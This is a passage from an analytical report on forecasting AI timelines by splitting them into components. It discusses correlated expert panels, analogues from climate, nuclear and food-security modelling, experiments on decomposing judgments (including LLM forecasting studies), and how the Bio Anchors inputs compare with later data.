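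Independence can still fail when the same data bear on two components. Suppose the two growth rates start out independent, with the same ranges as before. Then a study of benchmark scores finds that effective compute has been growing by 1.0 orders of magnitude a year, with a standard error of 0.1, and both panels expect the past rate to continue. Each panel can narrow its range, to a standard deviation of 0.13 for compute and 0.14 for algorithms. But the total growth rate is now almost fixed, so if compute has grown faster than expected, algorithms must have improved more slowly, and the correlation between the two rates is about −0.76. A modeller who includes this correlation gets a 90% range of 5.2 to 7.1 years. One who treats the panels' new ranges as independent gets 4.6 to 8.7 years, which is more than twice as wide.

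Much of the evidence about AI progress constrains the estimates for compute and methods together. A benchmark score or a METR time horizon, for example, reflects the combined effect of more compute and better methods. Experiments that isolate one component are more useful to separate panels. Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition study isolated algorithmic progress by holding performance fixed and measuring only the compute needed to reach it. A panel on algorithmic progress can use a result like that without changing the compute panel's estimates. But as Cotra's experience shows, an experiment that isolates one component may still measure the wrong thing.

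Smith and colleagues recommend an agreed protocol for deciding which evidence to admit, modelled on the Cochrane reviews in medicine, which select studies by strict rules. Some statisticians go further and deliberately block information from passing between modules. A protocol excludes evidence that a panel finds convincing but can't yet defend in public. Their example is an unpublished study suggesting that forecasts of cancers after Chernobyl had been greatly exaggerated. The combined result is therefore deliberately conservative, and they present it as a benchmark for further discussion. This could be a serious drawback in AI, because an organiser recruits laboratory staff partly for their knowledge of unpublished results, which a strict protocol would exclude.

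When no protocol can separate the evidence, Smith and colleagues use approximations. They say that preliminary results are promising, provided that analysts keep checking whether the assumed structure still fits the data. AI forecasters would probably need to rely on this support, which is weaker than a proof.

### Giving a shared cause its own panel

When two panels could contradict each other about a shared quantity, such as the price of oil, Barons and colleagues recommend moving that quantity from both panels to a new one. The original panels then give their answers conditional on the new panel's forecast, as Barons and Shenvi explain.

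For the two growth rates, the shared quantity might be investment in AI. Suppose an investment panel considers a boom and a slump equally likely. The compute panel expects growth of 0.65 orders of magnitude a year in a boom and 0.39 in a slump, and the algorithms panel expects 0.63 and 0.33. The averages are still 0.52 and 0.48. If the panels' uncertainty within each case brings the overall standard deviations back to 0.16 and 0.20, the correlation between the two rates is about 0.6, although the panels never discussed it.

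The UK food-security system applies this approach on a larger scale. Barons and colleagues built it to show how a government or council could compare policies to reduce household food insecurity. It divides 16 variables among nine panels covering the economy, demography, weather, oil prices, food supply, food costs, the cost of living, earnings and benefits, and household income. Forecasts pass in one direction. The economy panel informs the panels on oil, earnings and the cost of living, and the food-supply panel informs the one on food costs. Food costs and household income then determine two outcomes: hospital admissions involving malnutrition, and the share of pupils at the end of key stage 4 (age about 16) whom the government classifies as disadvantaged.

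Each panel's model is a set of simple regressions. The one for food costs is:

Food costs = θ₀ + θ₁ × food production + θ₂ × food imports + θ₃ × energy costs + error

The coefficients θ can drift from year to year. Dependence between panels comes from the inputs they share. If a simulation run draws a high oil price, energy becomes more expensive, which changes the cost of food, housing and living in general. Those costs in turn change household income. Food costs and household income are therefore correlated without anyone estimating a correlation between them. Because the utility function isn't linear, the system calculates its average by random draws.

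With no change in policy, the expected score is 0.240, where lower is better. It rises to 0.281 if food costs go up by 25%, which Barons and colleagues thought could follow a no-deal Brexit, and falls to 0.209 if food costs go down by 25%. If food costs fall by 15% and household income rises by 15%, the score is 0.223. The score excludes the cost of the policies, which Barons and colleagues leave decision-makers to weigh afterwards.

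The system is a proof of concept, and no panel of experts took part. Barons and colleagues chose a plausible model for each panel and fitted it to public statistics for 2008 to 2018. That gives eleven yearly observations, and the equation for household income alone has five coefficients. They left out social unrest, which council officers had named as an important outcome, because they had no data on it. The weather panel's only variable, the number of frosty days, isn't in any of the other equations, even though the diagram of the panels shows weather influencing food supply. The example shows that the calculations work, but it provides no evidence on whether nine real panels would forecast better than one team.

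A network of this kind can represent feedback loops only with delays, because influences can't form a circle within a single time step. In the pollinator model, the pressure from pests and disease in one period affects the pressure in the next, and beekeepers' training improves their competence a period later. An AI forecast could treat revenue and investment in the same way, with this year's revenue paying for next year's chips. The compute panel would then have to give a forecast for each step, conditional on the revenue up to that point, which is much more work than estimating one average growth rate.

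### Climate damages in four modules

Climate economists have had to choose between combining whole models and combining parts when estimating the social cost of carbon, which is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The US government has used this figure to assess regulations. An interagency working group estimated it by running three complete models, DICE, FUND and PAGE, and pooling their results. The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) recommended replacing this procedure with a single framework of four modules.

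The socioeconomic module projects population, output and emissions. The climate module turns emissions into temperatures and sea levels, the damages module turns those into monetary losses, and the discounting module converts future losses into a present value. Analysts find the cost of one ton of emissions by comparing a baseline with the same baseline plus a pulse of extra emissions.

The committee objected to pooling the three models because their developers had made uncoordinated choices, so the models responded differently even when the working group gave them the same long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Averaging them would have been informative if each had represented a serious view of how the climate works. With separate modules, climate scientists can review the climate part and economists the economic parts, and each module can represent the uncertainty in its own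 field. The argument also applies to AI timelines. The spread between Bio Anchors and GATE partly reflects modelling decisions, and averaging them counts Cotra's training requirements twice.

The proposed framework handles dependence mainly by sending several modules the same projection of population and economic output, which affect emissions, the value of what climate change can damage, and the discount rate. The link to the discount rate was new, because the working group had been using fixed rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%. A future with rapid growth has more property at risk, but its inhabitants are richer, so losing a dollar hurts them less, which justifies a higher discount rate. The rate matters a good deal over long periods, since a loss of $1,000 a century from now is worth $52 today at 3% and less than $8 at 5%. If the discounting module didn't account for growth, it would apply the same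 rate to rich and poor futures.

Effects in the opposite direction are harder to include. Climate damage may reduce economic output and therefore later emissions, while hotter weather may raise emissions by increasing the use of air conditioning. The National Academies describe missing such interactions as the main risk of concentrating on individual modules. The older models did little better, since all three took emissions as given and two also took output as given. The committee recommended including an interaction if research finds that it significantly changes the result. Applying that rule requires an estimate of the interaction, and the committee noted that many studies examined one interaction at a time, often in a single country or region.

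In March 2017, shortly after the committee had reported, President Trump disbanded the working group that was meant to use the framework, according to *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide* in Issues in Science and Technology. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, took up the socioeconomic module. It surveyed experts on long-run economic growth and, separately, experts on emissions, and asked the emissions experts how their forecasts would change with the rate of growth. This is the same kind of conditional question as the one about algorithms and compute, put to real specialists about a component with enormous uncertainty. With their answers, a simulation that draws a fast-growing economy can draw emissions to match.

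### Expert panels on reactor accidents

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used separate expert panels for *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150, 1990), which assessed the risk of severe accidents at five American nuclear power plants. The panels gave their judgement on the issues that analysts expected to contribute most to that risk. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150*, this allowed the analysts to include a comprehensive uncertainty analysis, which the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had lacked.

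*Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* divides the experts' judgements by subject into several volumes. The volume by Harper, Breeding and colleagues covers events inside the reactor vessel, and a companion volume by Breeding (1992) covers how the plant's structures would respond. The organisers selected experts with diverse opinions and trained them in giving probabilities. The experts prepared their own analyses and discussed them with the panel before giving their probabilities. For some other issues, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used the project's own staff as the panel instead of outside specialists, much as Epoch AI later polled its own staff for the Direct Approach.

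A reactor accident is easier to divide because it has stages. One panel can estimate conditions inside the vessel, and another can estimate how much pressure the containment building can withstand. For NUREG-1150, analysts sampled the uncertain inputs together, correlating those they expected to vary together, and ran each set of values through the whole chain of models. These correlations can greatly change the estimated probability of a rare event. Suppose an accident produces a pressure of 5 units and the containment can withstand 8, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. If the two are independent, the containment fails in 1.7% of cases. The failure rate falls to 0.04% with a correlation of +0.6 and rises to 4.7% with a correlation of −0.6.

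Here a positive correlation reduces the risk, because failure depends on the difference between the gas pressure and the structure's strength, not their sum. Great heat could raise the pressure and weaken the structure at the same time, which would make the correlation negative and failure more likely. Independence may still seem reasonable, because gas pressure doesn't determine how well a wall was built. An AI forecast has the same form when it compares available compute with an uncertain capability threshold, so the sign of each correlation deserves as much attention as its size.

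In the 1990s the European Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran a joint project on the consequences of a radioactive release, with separate panels for subjects such as the spread of the plume, contamination of the food chain and late health effects. They expected the inputs of their computer models to depend on each other, so they asked experts directly about some of the correlations and derived others by probabilistic inversion. In this technique, analysts ask experts about quantities that are measurable in principle, then search for distributions of the model's parameters that would reproduce the answers.

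The width of a plume, for example, can follow a formula such as width = a × distance^b. Experts rarely have an opinion about a and b, but they can estimate how wide a plume is likely to be at various distances. Several combinations of a and b may fit their estimate for a given distance, with a higher a requiring a lower b. Inverting the estimates to get a and b therefore produces a correlation between the two parameters that nobody had to estimate directly.

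Kwa's timeline model could use the same technique. Specialists would find it hard to judge two of its quantities, the share of research tasks that AI has automated and the return to research labour, α. Laboratory staff might have a better idea of how much AI has increased their total research output. If they put the increase at 20% with staff numbers and compute unchanged, the model can match it with 60% of tasks automated and an α of 0.2, or with 30% automated and an α of about 0.5. If separate panels estimated the share and α, each could choose a reasonable number, but the two numbers together could imply an increase that no laboratory has seen.

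## What do experiments say about splitting a judgment into parts?

Combining separate answers is useful only if people judge the parts better than they would judge the whole. Researchers have tested this since the 1970s, usually by asking half of a group for an answer and the other half for the parts needed to calculate it. Most of the questions are about ordinary facts, because the researchers needed to know the right answers.

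### Large numbers and small ones

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students at the Wharton School up to five questions each. For one question, half of the students estimated directly how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. The others estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with cameras, the share of those families that had Polaroids, the number of packs each owner used and the share of film that was colour. The score was an error ratio, calculated by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and if the true value is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both score 5.

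In 13 comparisons across three groups of students, splitting a question into parts produced worse estimates once and significantly better ones nine times. For the annual tobacco crop, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones. Splitting helped most where the students knew least. It made little difference for the number of American families, which they estimated almost correctly without it. For the number of postcards that Philadelphia pupils had written for a chewing-gum contest (66.5 million), splitting lowered the median error ratio in one group from 831 to 148, which was still too inaccurate to be useful.

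The experimenters had chosen the parts for the students, partly because people would know something about them. When 11 students broke up two of the problems on their own, they did worse on both than 11 who received a ready-made breakdown, though the differences were not significant.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting a problem helps mainly because people no longer have to estimate very large numbers. One piece of evidence was that the 1975 article had misprinted the postcard count as 66.5 billion, and other papers had repeated the figure without anyone questioning it. To test the idea, they recruited 280 people through the University of Oregon's student newspaper, randomly assigned them direct or split versions of ten problems, and collected 1,078 estimates. The table gives the average error ratios (geometric means).

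| Quantity | Correct answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1933 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
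| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting helped with five of the six large quantities and hurt with three of the four small ones. The typical gain on the large quantities was about fourfold. MacGregor and Armstrong report a gain of roughly 20-fold because they subtracted one error ratio from the other instead of dividing them. Dividing also puts the median increase in error on the small quantities at about 50%, not the 458% they report. Only three of the five gains on large quantities and one of the three losses on small ones were statistically significant.

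The significant loss is the most interesting result for AI forecasters. People who guessed the number of Argentine immigrants directly were wrong by a factor of five, while those who calculated it from components were wrong by a factor of 47. One component was the population of the United States, which the median participant already had wrong by a factor of two. Splitting the question had replaced a modest number with a calculation that contained a huge one. Timeline models similarly derive a date from a huge number, such as GATE's threshold of 10^36.5 FLOP, but they use the logarithm of the threshold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an error by a factor of 47 in the threshold moves the date by less than two years.

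Even when the total is large, the parts also have to be easier to estimate than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong checked this on six problems by measuring how much people disagreed. In three of them, the coin, the presidents and the wheat, people disagreed less about the parts than about the whole. Only the wheat harvest combined easier parts with a large and uncertain total, and there splitting cut the error nearly sevenfold. They advise trying the question on about 20 people first, and splitting it only if the answer seems to run to seven digits or more and people disagree less about the parts. They admit that the number of digits depends on the unit, since the distance from New York to San Francisco becomes an extreme number when measured in inches. Their rule therefore gives little guidance for a forecast whose answer is a year.

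They also report that Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) found that splitting helped with three quantities of at least eight digits, such as the 1986 sales of a drugstore chain in Hawaii. That fits the theory, but these are three more large quantities, so they provide no evidence about whether splitting helps with small ones.

A less encouraging result came from Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, who asked for ranges as well as best guesses. Their participants gave five points of a probability distribution for each of a set of almanac quantities. Some did this directly, some gave distributions for components that the experimenters had chosen, and some chose the components themselves. Splitting had no significant effect on the accuracy of the medians, whoever had chosen the parts. Nor did it improve calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies.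 (According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the participants did find the parts easier to estimate than the whole, so that feeling is a poor guide.)

Splitting changed the direction of the error. Direct estimates tended to be too low, with many true values above the range's 99th percentile, while split estimates tended to be too high, with many true values below the 1st. If the same happens with AI forecasts, the truth may lie between a modular forecast and a holistic one, so a modular forecast that disagrees with the holistic one hasn't necessarily corrected it. In that case, averaging the two would be better than trusting either. People seem inclined to do this. In a 1991 experiment that MacGregor and Armstrong describe, participants who had two estimates of a quantity from different methods generally settled somewhere in the middle.

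### Probabilities of events

Forecasters often split a probability instead of a quantity. For example, they can estimate the chance that A and B both happen by multiplying the chance of A by the chance of B given A. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, tested this on 36 people forecasting real events. The calculated probabilities were no better than direct estimates for the compound event in either calibration or resolution, which is how well forecasts separate events that happened from events that didn't. The participants also judged compound events about as well as simple ones, so compound events posed little extra difficulty that splitting could remove.

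Another way is to pick a related event B and average over the two cases:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

Someone who doesn't know whether a city has a million inhabitants could estimate the chance that it is a national capital, then the chance that it has a million inhabitants if it is a capital and if it isn't. The overall probability can be calculated from these three estimates. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher tested this method on graduate business students in two experiments with 32 general-knowledge questions. The calculated answers were more accurate than direct ones, and more consistent when students repeated the questionnaire. The researchers suggest that the arithmetic averages out random errors and makes extreme probabilities less common.

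The two studies differ in subject and method, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But there is a mathematical reason to expect averaging to work better than multiplying.

### Which errors cancel

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer derived the random error of a recombined probability from the properties of its parts in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988). Random error is how much a person's answers would vary if she answered the same question repeatedly with no memory of her earlier answers. Kleinmuntz's plan for further experiments, *Psychometric Investigations of Decomposition Methods in Subjective Probability Assessment*, distinguishes random error from systematic error, which pushes every answer in the same direction.

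Suppose B has a 50% chance, and A has a 70% chance if B happens and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The formula then gives A a 50% chance. If the errors in the three judgments are independent, each with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the result has a standard deviation of only about eight. It is therefore more reliable than a direct judgment that varies as much as each part. But if A has a 90% chance when B happens and a 10% chance when it doesn't, the standard deviation rises to about 11 points, because most of any error about B carries into the answer. A good event to condition on is therefore one that affects A's chance without nearly deciding whether A happens.

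None of this reduces systematic error. If the judge is ten points too optimistic about A in both cases, the weighted average is also ten points too high.

Multiplying estimates can compound their errors. If five components are each typically wrong by 20% in a random direction, some errors offset one another, but the product is still typically wrong by about 50%. If all five are 20% too high, the product is two and a half times the right value. MacGregor and Armstrong give an example with two components, where errors of 20% in the same direction produce an error of 44% (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). Splitting a quantity into factors therefore helps only when the direct guess would have been worse than the combined error of the parts. The direct guess was wrong by a factor of 46 for the wheat harvest, but by a factor of only 1.23 for the American presidents, where splitting had almost no room to improve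 it.

The same distinction applies to sums. In *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991) worked out when adding up simpler judgments about someone's preferences gives a more consistent total than asking for the total. They warned that inconsistencies in the parts can carry over into the total. The same is true of adding growth rates for compute and algorithms, so a positive covariance between the two widened the forecast in the previous section.

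Asking more people reduces random error, but only to the extent that their errors are independent. If all fifty members of a panel share a bias, their combined answer will have little random error but will still be biased.

### Long chains and lists of options

Multiplying probabilities works worst when the chain is long and every stage has the same bias. This error is called the multiple-stage fallacy, and Nate Silver's six hurdles for Donald Trump, described at the start of the report, are an example. Each estimate can look reasonable while the product is far off. If a forecaster gives each of ten stages a 60% chance when 80% would be right, his final answer is 0.6% instead of 10.7%, which is too low by a factor of almost 18.

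The objection needs a reason why errors at different stages should point the same way. One candidate comes from research on how people spread probability over a list. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, show that people's probabilities lean towards an even split among whatever events the analyst has listed. They call this partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the analyst has partitioned the possibilities. A simple way to represent it is:

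Stated probability = 0.7 × considered probability + 0.3 × (1 ÷ number of options)

With these weights, which are invented for illustration, an outcome that someone would otherwise put at 10% gets 22% as one of two options and 13% as one of five. Karger and colleagues gave economists three scenarios for AI in 2030. An even split would have put 33% on each, and the economists gave the rapid scenario 14%. If Karger and colleagues had divided the rapid scenario into two, its combined probability might have been higher, even with the economists' opinions of AI unchanged.

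Each stage in a chain has two options, success and failure, so answers lean towards 50%. Under the formula above, a stage that should get 90% gets 78%, and over six such stages the product falls from 53% to 23%. Critics call this error the multiple-stage fallacy. But if every stage should get 20%, each gets 29%, and the product is about nine times too high, though still tiny. So the bias pushes the product towards zero when the stages are individually likely, which is also when the outcome has a serious chance of happening.

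Critics also complain that a chain ignores routes around a stage. A forecaster can add those routes, but listing routes makes an event look likely, just as listing obstacles makes it look unlikely. If she lists five independent routes and gives each a moderate-looking 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67%. One sensible check is to estimate the probability both ways, since a large gap between the answers means that at least one is wrong. Another is to ask for the whole probability directly and investigate if it differs a lot from the product of the stage probabilities.

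The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* names several writers who argue that multiplying the probabilities of stages reliably gives a result that is too low, and several forecasters, including Silver and Carlsmith, who have used the method. It concludes that hardly anyone has tested this, and quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised at how few studies had compared split forecasts with a control group of holistic ones. Most of the successes they found involved extending a series of past data. For example, forecasters did better when they estimated the trend and the seasonal pattern separately, or when they judged the effect of each special event separately instead of all at once. The review also cites a warning that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if answering so many questions tires people.

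A series of monthly sales is very different from a chain of conditions about AI. The study by Wright and colleagues is closer, since they multiplied probabilities of real events, but their finding that compound forecasts brought no benefit doesn't show that long chains are biased downwards. One commenter on the post objects that the evidence against splitting is as weak as the evidence for it. Another thinks the only possible general answer is "it depends", because some questions, such as the mass of the Earth, are plainly easier to answer in pieces. That seems right, and the multiple-stage fallacy remains a plausible hazard. Its arithmetic is known, but not how often it occurs.

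### Language models that answer sub-questions first

The missing experiments are easier to run with language models, which, unlike people, don't tire after hundreds of questions. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

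In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 yes-or-no questions about December 2024. They compared a simple request for a probability with 37 prompts that added an instruction. Three of these prompts asked the model to split the judgment in some way, and none of the three made a significant difference. The score was 0.007 worse with event decomposition, 0.008 worse with a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from simpler quantities), and 0.008 better with time decomposition.

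This tests only a weak form of splitting, because the model was told to split the question but was given neither a worked-out set of parts nor fresh research on them. Some of the questions hardly have parts, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature on 15 December than a week earlier.

A second experiment, which added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, included a longer procedure written by superforecasters. The model gives odds for a statement, thinks of two or three related statements, gives new odds assuming each is true, and then gives an overall figure. This raised the Brier score by 0.023. The increase was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not in a simpler one after correcting for the number of prompts. The procedure looks like the method that worked for business students, but differs in that the model never has to say how likely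 the related statements are, or what the odds would be if they were false. It therefore can't apply the averaging formula and has to combine the parts intuitively, and in theory there is no reason to expect random errors to cancel when it does.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough version in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They used 500 questions about the last months of 2025, on subjects such as drug approvals, court cases and diplomacy. An AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions for each. GPT-5 researched and forecast these, and Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the main question using all of that material. Its Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 when it had only the research on the main question.

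Bosse and colleagues call the improvement significant, although it appeared in 94.4% of their random resamples of the questions, slightly short of the usual 95%. It came entirely from calibration, where the error fell from 0.026 to 0.008. Resolution got a little worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083, so the sub-questions made the probabilities more realistic without making the model better at telling which events would happen.

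The improvement also can't all be attributed to splitting. The sub-questions involved several extra rounds of research, which the model did two days later, when more news was available. A fair control would have put the same effort into the undivided question on the same day. The experiment was meant to show that extra work improves forecasts on this question set, and it does so reasonably well. It is weaker evidence on whether that work should take the form of sub-questions.

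The forum post suggests that four people could make 70 forecasts in under six hours and find out whether multiplying probabilities works. But if a gain of 0.009 is statistically borderline with 500 questions, 70 forecasts would reveal only a very large effect.

### One mind for all the parts

In the experiments of Armstrong, MacGregor and Henrion, each person who received a split problem answered all of its parts. The business students and Wright's forecasters were not specialists in one component, and GPT-5 answered every sub-question that Bosse and colleagues gave it. MacGregor and Armstrong mention that a forecaster could give the parts to different experts, but they didn't try it. These studies therefore measure what happens when people rearrange the knowledge they already have. They don't test the main argument for modular AI forecasts, which is that no single person has all the knowledge.

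Dividing a judgment among specialists could work better than these results suggest. Each specialist might make smaller errors, though the forecasting tournaments have shown little sign of this so far. An optimist who estimates all five components will be too optimistic about each. Five specialists may have different biases that partly offset one another, unless they are all too optimistic about their own fields.

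Dividing a question among separate panels could also do worse, since the panels can contradict each other. A person who answers every part probably has one picture of the future in mind, so experiments that work this way would not reveal the problem.

To separate these effects, an organiser could put a set of resolvable questions to people from several fields and collect forecasts in four ways. Some people would forecast each question as a whole, and others would each answer all of its parts. Specialists would answer the parts in their own fields, then swap and answer each other's. If the swapped forecasts were as accurate as the matched ones, any advantage over a single person would come from using several people rather than from matching parts to specialists.

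## How have component forecasts and the models built on them fared?

Nobody has run that experiment on AI timelines, but some of the models are now old enough for a partial check. Forecasters who estimated components in 2020 and 2022 gave figures for 2024 and 2025, and most of these can be compared with later measurements. Almost all of the final dates lie in 2030 or later, so they can't be checked yet. Critics who call a timeline model wrong usually mean that it disagrees with what well-informed people expect now, and those expectations could also be wrong.

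### Tournament forecasts in Cotra's model

Three questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament resembled inputs to Bio Anchors: the compute cost of the largest AI experiment, the price of computing power, and the efficiency of training on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Rose Hadshar entered the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's spreadsheet and kept Cotra's figures for everything else. The table's last column gives later estimates, mostly from Epoch AI.

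| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | About $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | About 9 months in recent years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | About 4.2 × 10¹⁸ by 2023 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.5 to 3 years, depending on the measure |
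| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 8 or 9 months |

The comparisons are rough. The superforecasters forecast the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Hadshar thinks this explains most of the difference in FLOP per dollar. Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time for spending combines a doubling every two years until 2040 with slower growth afterwards. All the forecast doubling and halving times cover periods of years or decades, so recent rates test only the early part of each forecast.

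Even so, the superforecasters' spending forecast quickly proved too low. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $50 million on training GPT-4 in 2022, the year of the tournament. GPT-4 wasn't released until the following March, so the public didn't know that spending had already passed the median forecast for 2024. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about eleven times that forecast and about 40% of Cotra's. The superforecasters' medians also imply that the largest training run in 2050 would cost about $300 million, which OpenAI seems to have exceeded within about two and a half years of the tournament.

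Many tournament forecasters multiplied current training costs by a modest factor. They pointed out that the largest runs had cost around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that language models might run short of text. Cotra instead asked what a company could afford. The leading companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and had market values approaching a trillion dollars, so she thought one of them might spend $100 billion on a final training run by 2040 if it expected a transformative model. Her method was better suited to a period in which companies changed their minds about what AI was worth. Her forecast was still too high, and after technology shares fell in 2022 she said a billion-dollar run by 2025 looked somewhat less likely.

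Some tournament forecasters worked from outdated hardware prices and unknowingly predicted that the lowest future price of computing would be higher than the price when they made their forecasts.

On algorithms, the superforecasters did better than Cotra. Some extended the image-recognition trend that she had also used, a halving every 16 months, and their forecasts were above the median. The others expected the trend to slow. The median forecasts imply a halving about every 19 months. That is a smaller slowdown than Cotra assumed, but she was also allowing for harder tasks, while the tournament's question covered only image recognition. The superforecasters still predicted slower progress than language model developers went on to make. Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time by a factor of 1.7, roughly Cotra's adjustment, and found that the model's results hardly changed.

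The next table shows the probability that somebody could afford enough compute for transformative AI, according to the model.

| | Cotra's inputs | Superforecasters' medians | Their most aggressive inputs | Their most conservative inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median year | 2050 | About 2090 | About 2065 | After 2100 |

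Growth in spending explains more of the 40-year difference than any other input. Cotra projects that a company will pay $100 billion for one training run in 2040, while the superforecasters' figures imply about $130 million, almost three orders of magnitude less.

Hadshar built the "most aggressive" column from the low end of the superforecasters' 90% range for hardware prices and the high ends for spending and algorithms. She treats the two outer columns as a 90% interval, which is right only if all three inputs miss in the same direction. If they vary independently, the true interval is narrower. Even these extreme inputs don't reach Cotra's 46% by 2050, so different best guesses don't fully explain the disagreement.

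### Thirty-five per cent or four?

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a probability of about 35% for transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked superforecasters directly about the same date in a survey after the tournament, the median forecast was 3.75% for transformative AI and 13% for artificial general intelligence. The model's probability is about nine times the direct forecast for transformative AI, but the two are not directly comparable because they refer to different events.

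Cotra defined transformative AI as having at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, whereas the survey defined it as causing a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. An economy growing at that rate doubles every five years. For AGI, the survey required cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation "in economic terms or otherwise". That is closer to what Cotra meant, so the survey's 13% for AGI is the fairer comparison. Using the AGI definition raises the survey's direct answer by a factor of about 3.5 and leaves a gap of a factor of 2.7. On a logarithmic scale, the definition accounts for slightly more than half of the original gap.

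Much of the rest could come from the structure of the model. The tournament didn't ask how much compute a transformative model would need, so Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution, though she thinks the forecasters probably wouldn't have accepted it. Their written arguments for late dates included a shortage of training data, deliberate slowdowns, economic crises and the possibility that the last part of the problem is the hardest. Someone who gave Cotra's model a 37% chance of being right, and ruled out AGI by 2070 if it was wrong, could consistently arrive at 13%.

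Cotra's model also calculates when the compute is attainable, not when someone uses it successfully. She expected this to make the probabilities too high for the next few years but too low for a date like 2075, because by then researchers might have found another route. In her view, the 35% is if anything too low, though the superforecasters evidently disagreed.

Some of the direct answers are also inconsistent with each other. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median superforecaster gave growth above 15% a 3.75% chance by 2070 but a 3% chance by 2100, although any such year before 2070 would also count for 2100. Seventy-eight superforecasters answered each question. If they were the same people and each had been consistent, the median for 2100 would have been at least as high as the median for 2070. The AI specialists' answers were more inconsistent,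 at 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100.

These inconsistencies make it hard to treat the holistic forecast as what the superforecasters really believed. During the tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and their median date for an "advanced AI" that passes four specified tests was 2060. They worked on those answers in teams and were rewarded for accuracy. The later survey had no teams or rewards, and it ran until February 2023, so some people answered after seeing ChatGPT. About 30 superforecasters supplied the inputs for the model and 78 answered the survey, so the two forecasts don't come from quite the same group.

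Nobody can say how much of the remaining gap is disagreement with Cotra and how much is confusion. Asking the superforecasters for their own distribution of training requirements would have helped a good deal. The results also depend heavily on the parts of a model that the forecasters did not supply, as another of Hadshar's comparisons shows. When she put their answers on spending and algorithms into the version of Epoch AI's Direct Approach she used, its median moved from 2036 to 2065. The probability by 2070 came out at 53%, compared with 35% when the same people's component forecasts were used in the other model.

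### Bio Anchors after six years

In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed Cotra's forecast component by component in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He credits her with foreseeing that progress would come mainly from building bigger data centres, and judges her figures for spending and hardware prices close. The large error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. With her rates and Davidson's, effective compute would have grown about 3.6-fold a year. Alexander puts the actual rate at 10.7-fold, from 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and a threefold gain from algorithms.

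The effect of each correction is easy to see with the gap of six orders of magnitude from the beginning of the report.

| Rates used | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to gain six orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Old forecasts | 3.6-fold | 10.8 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 9.0 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 6.5 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 5.8 |

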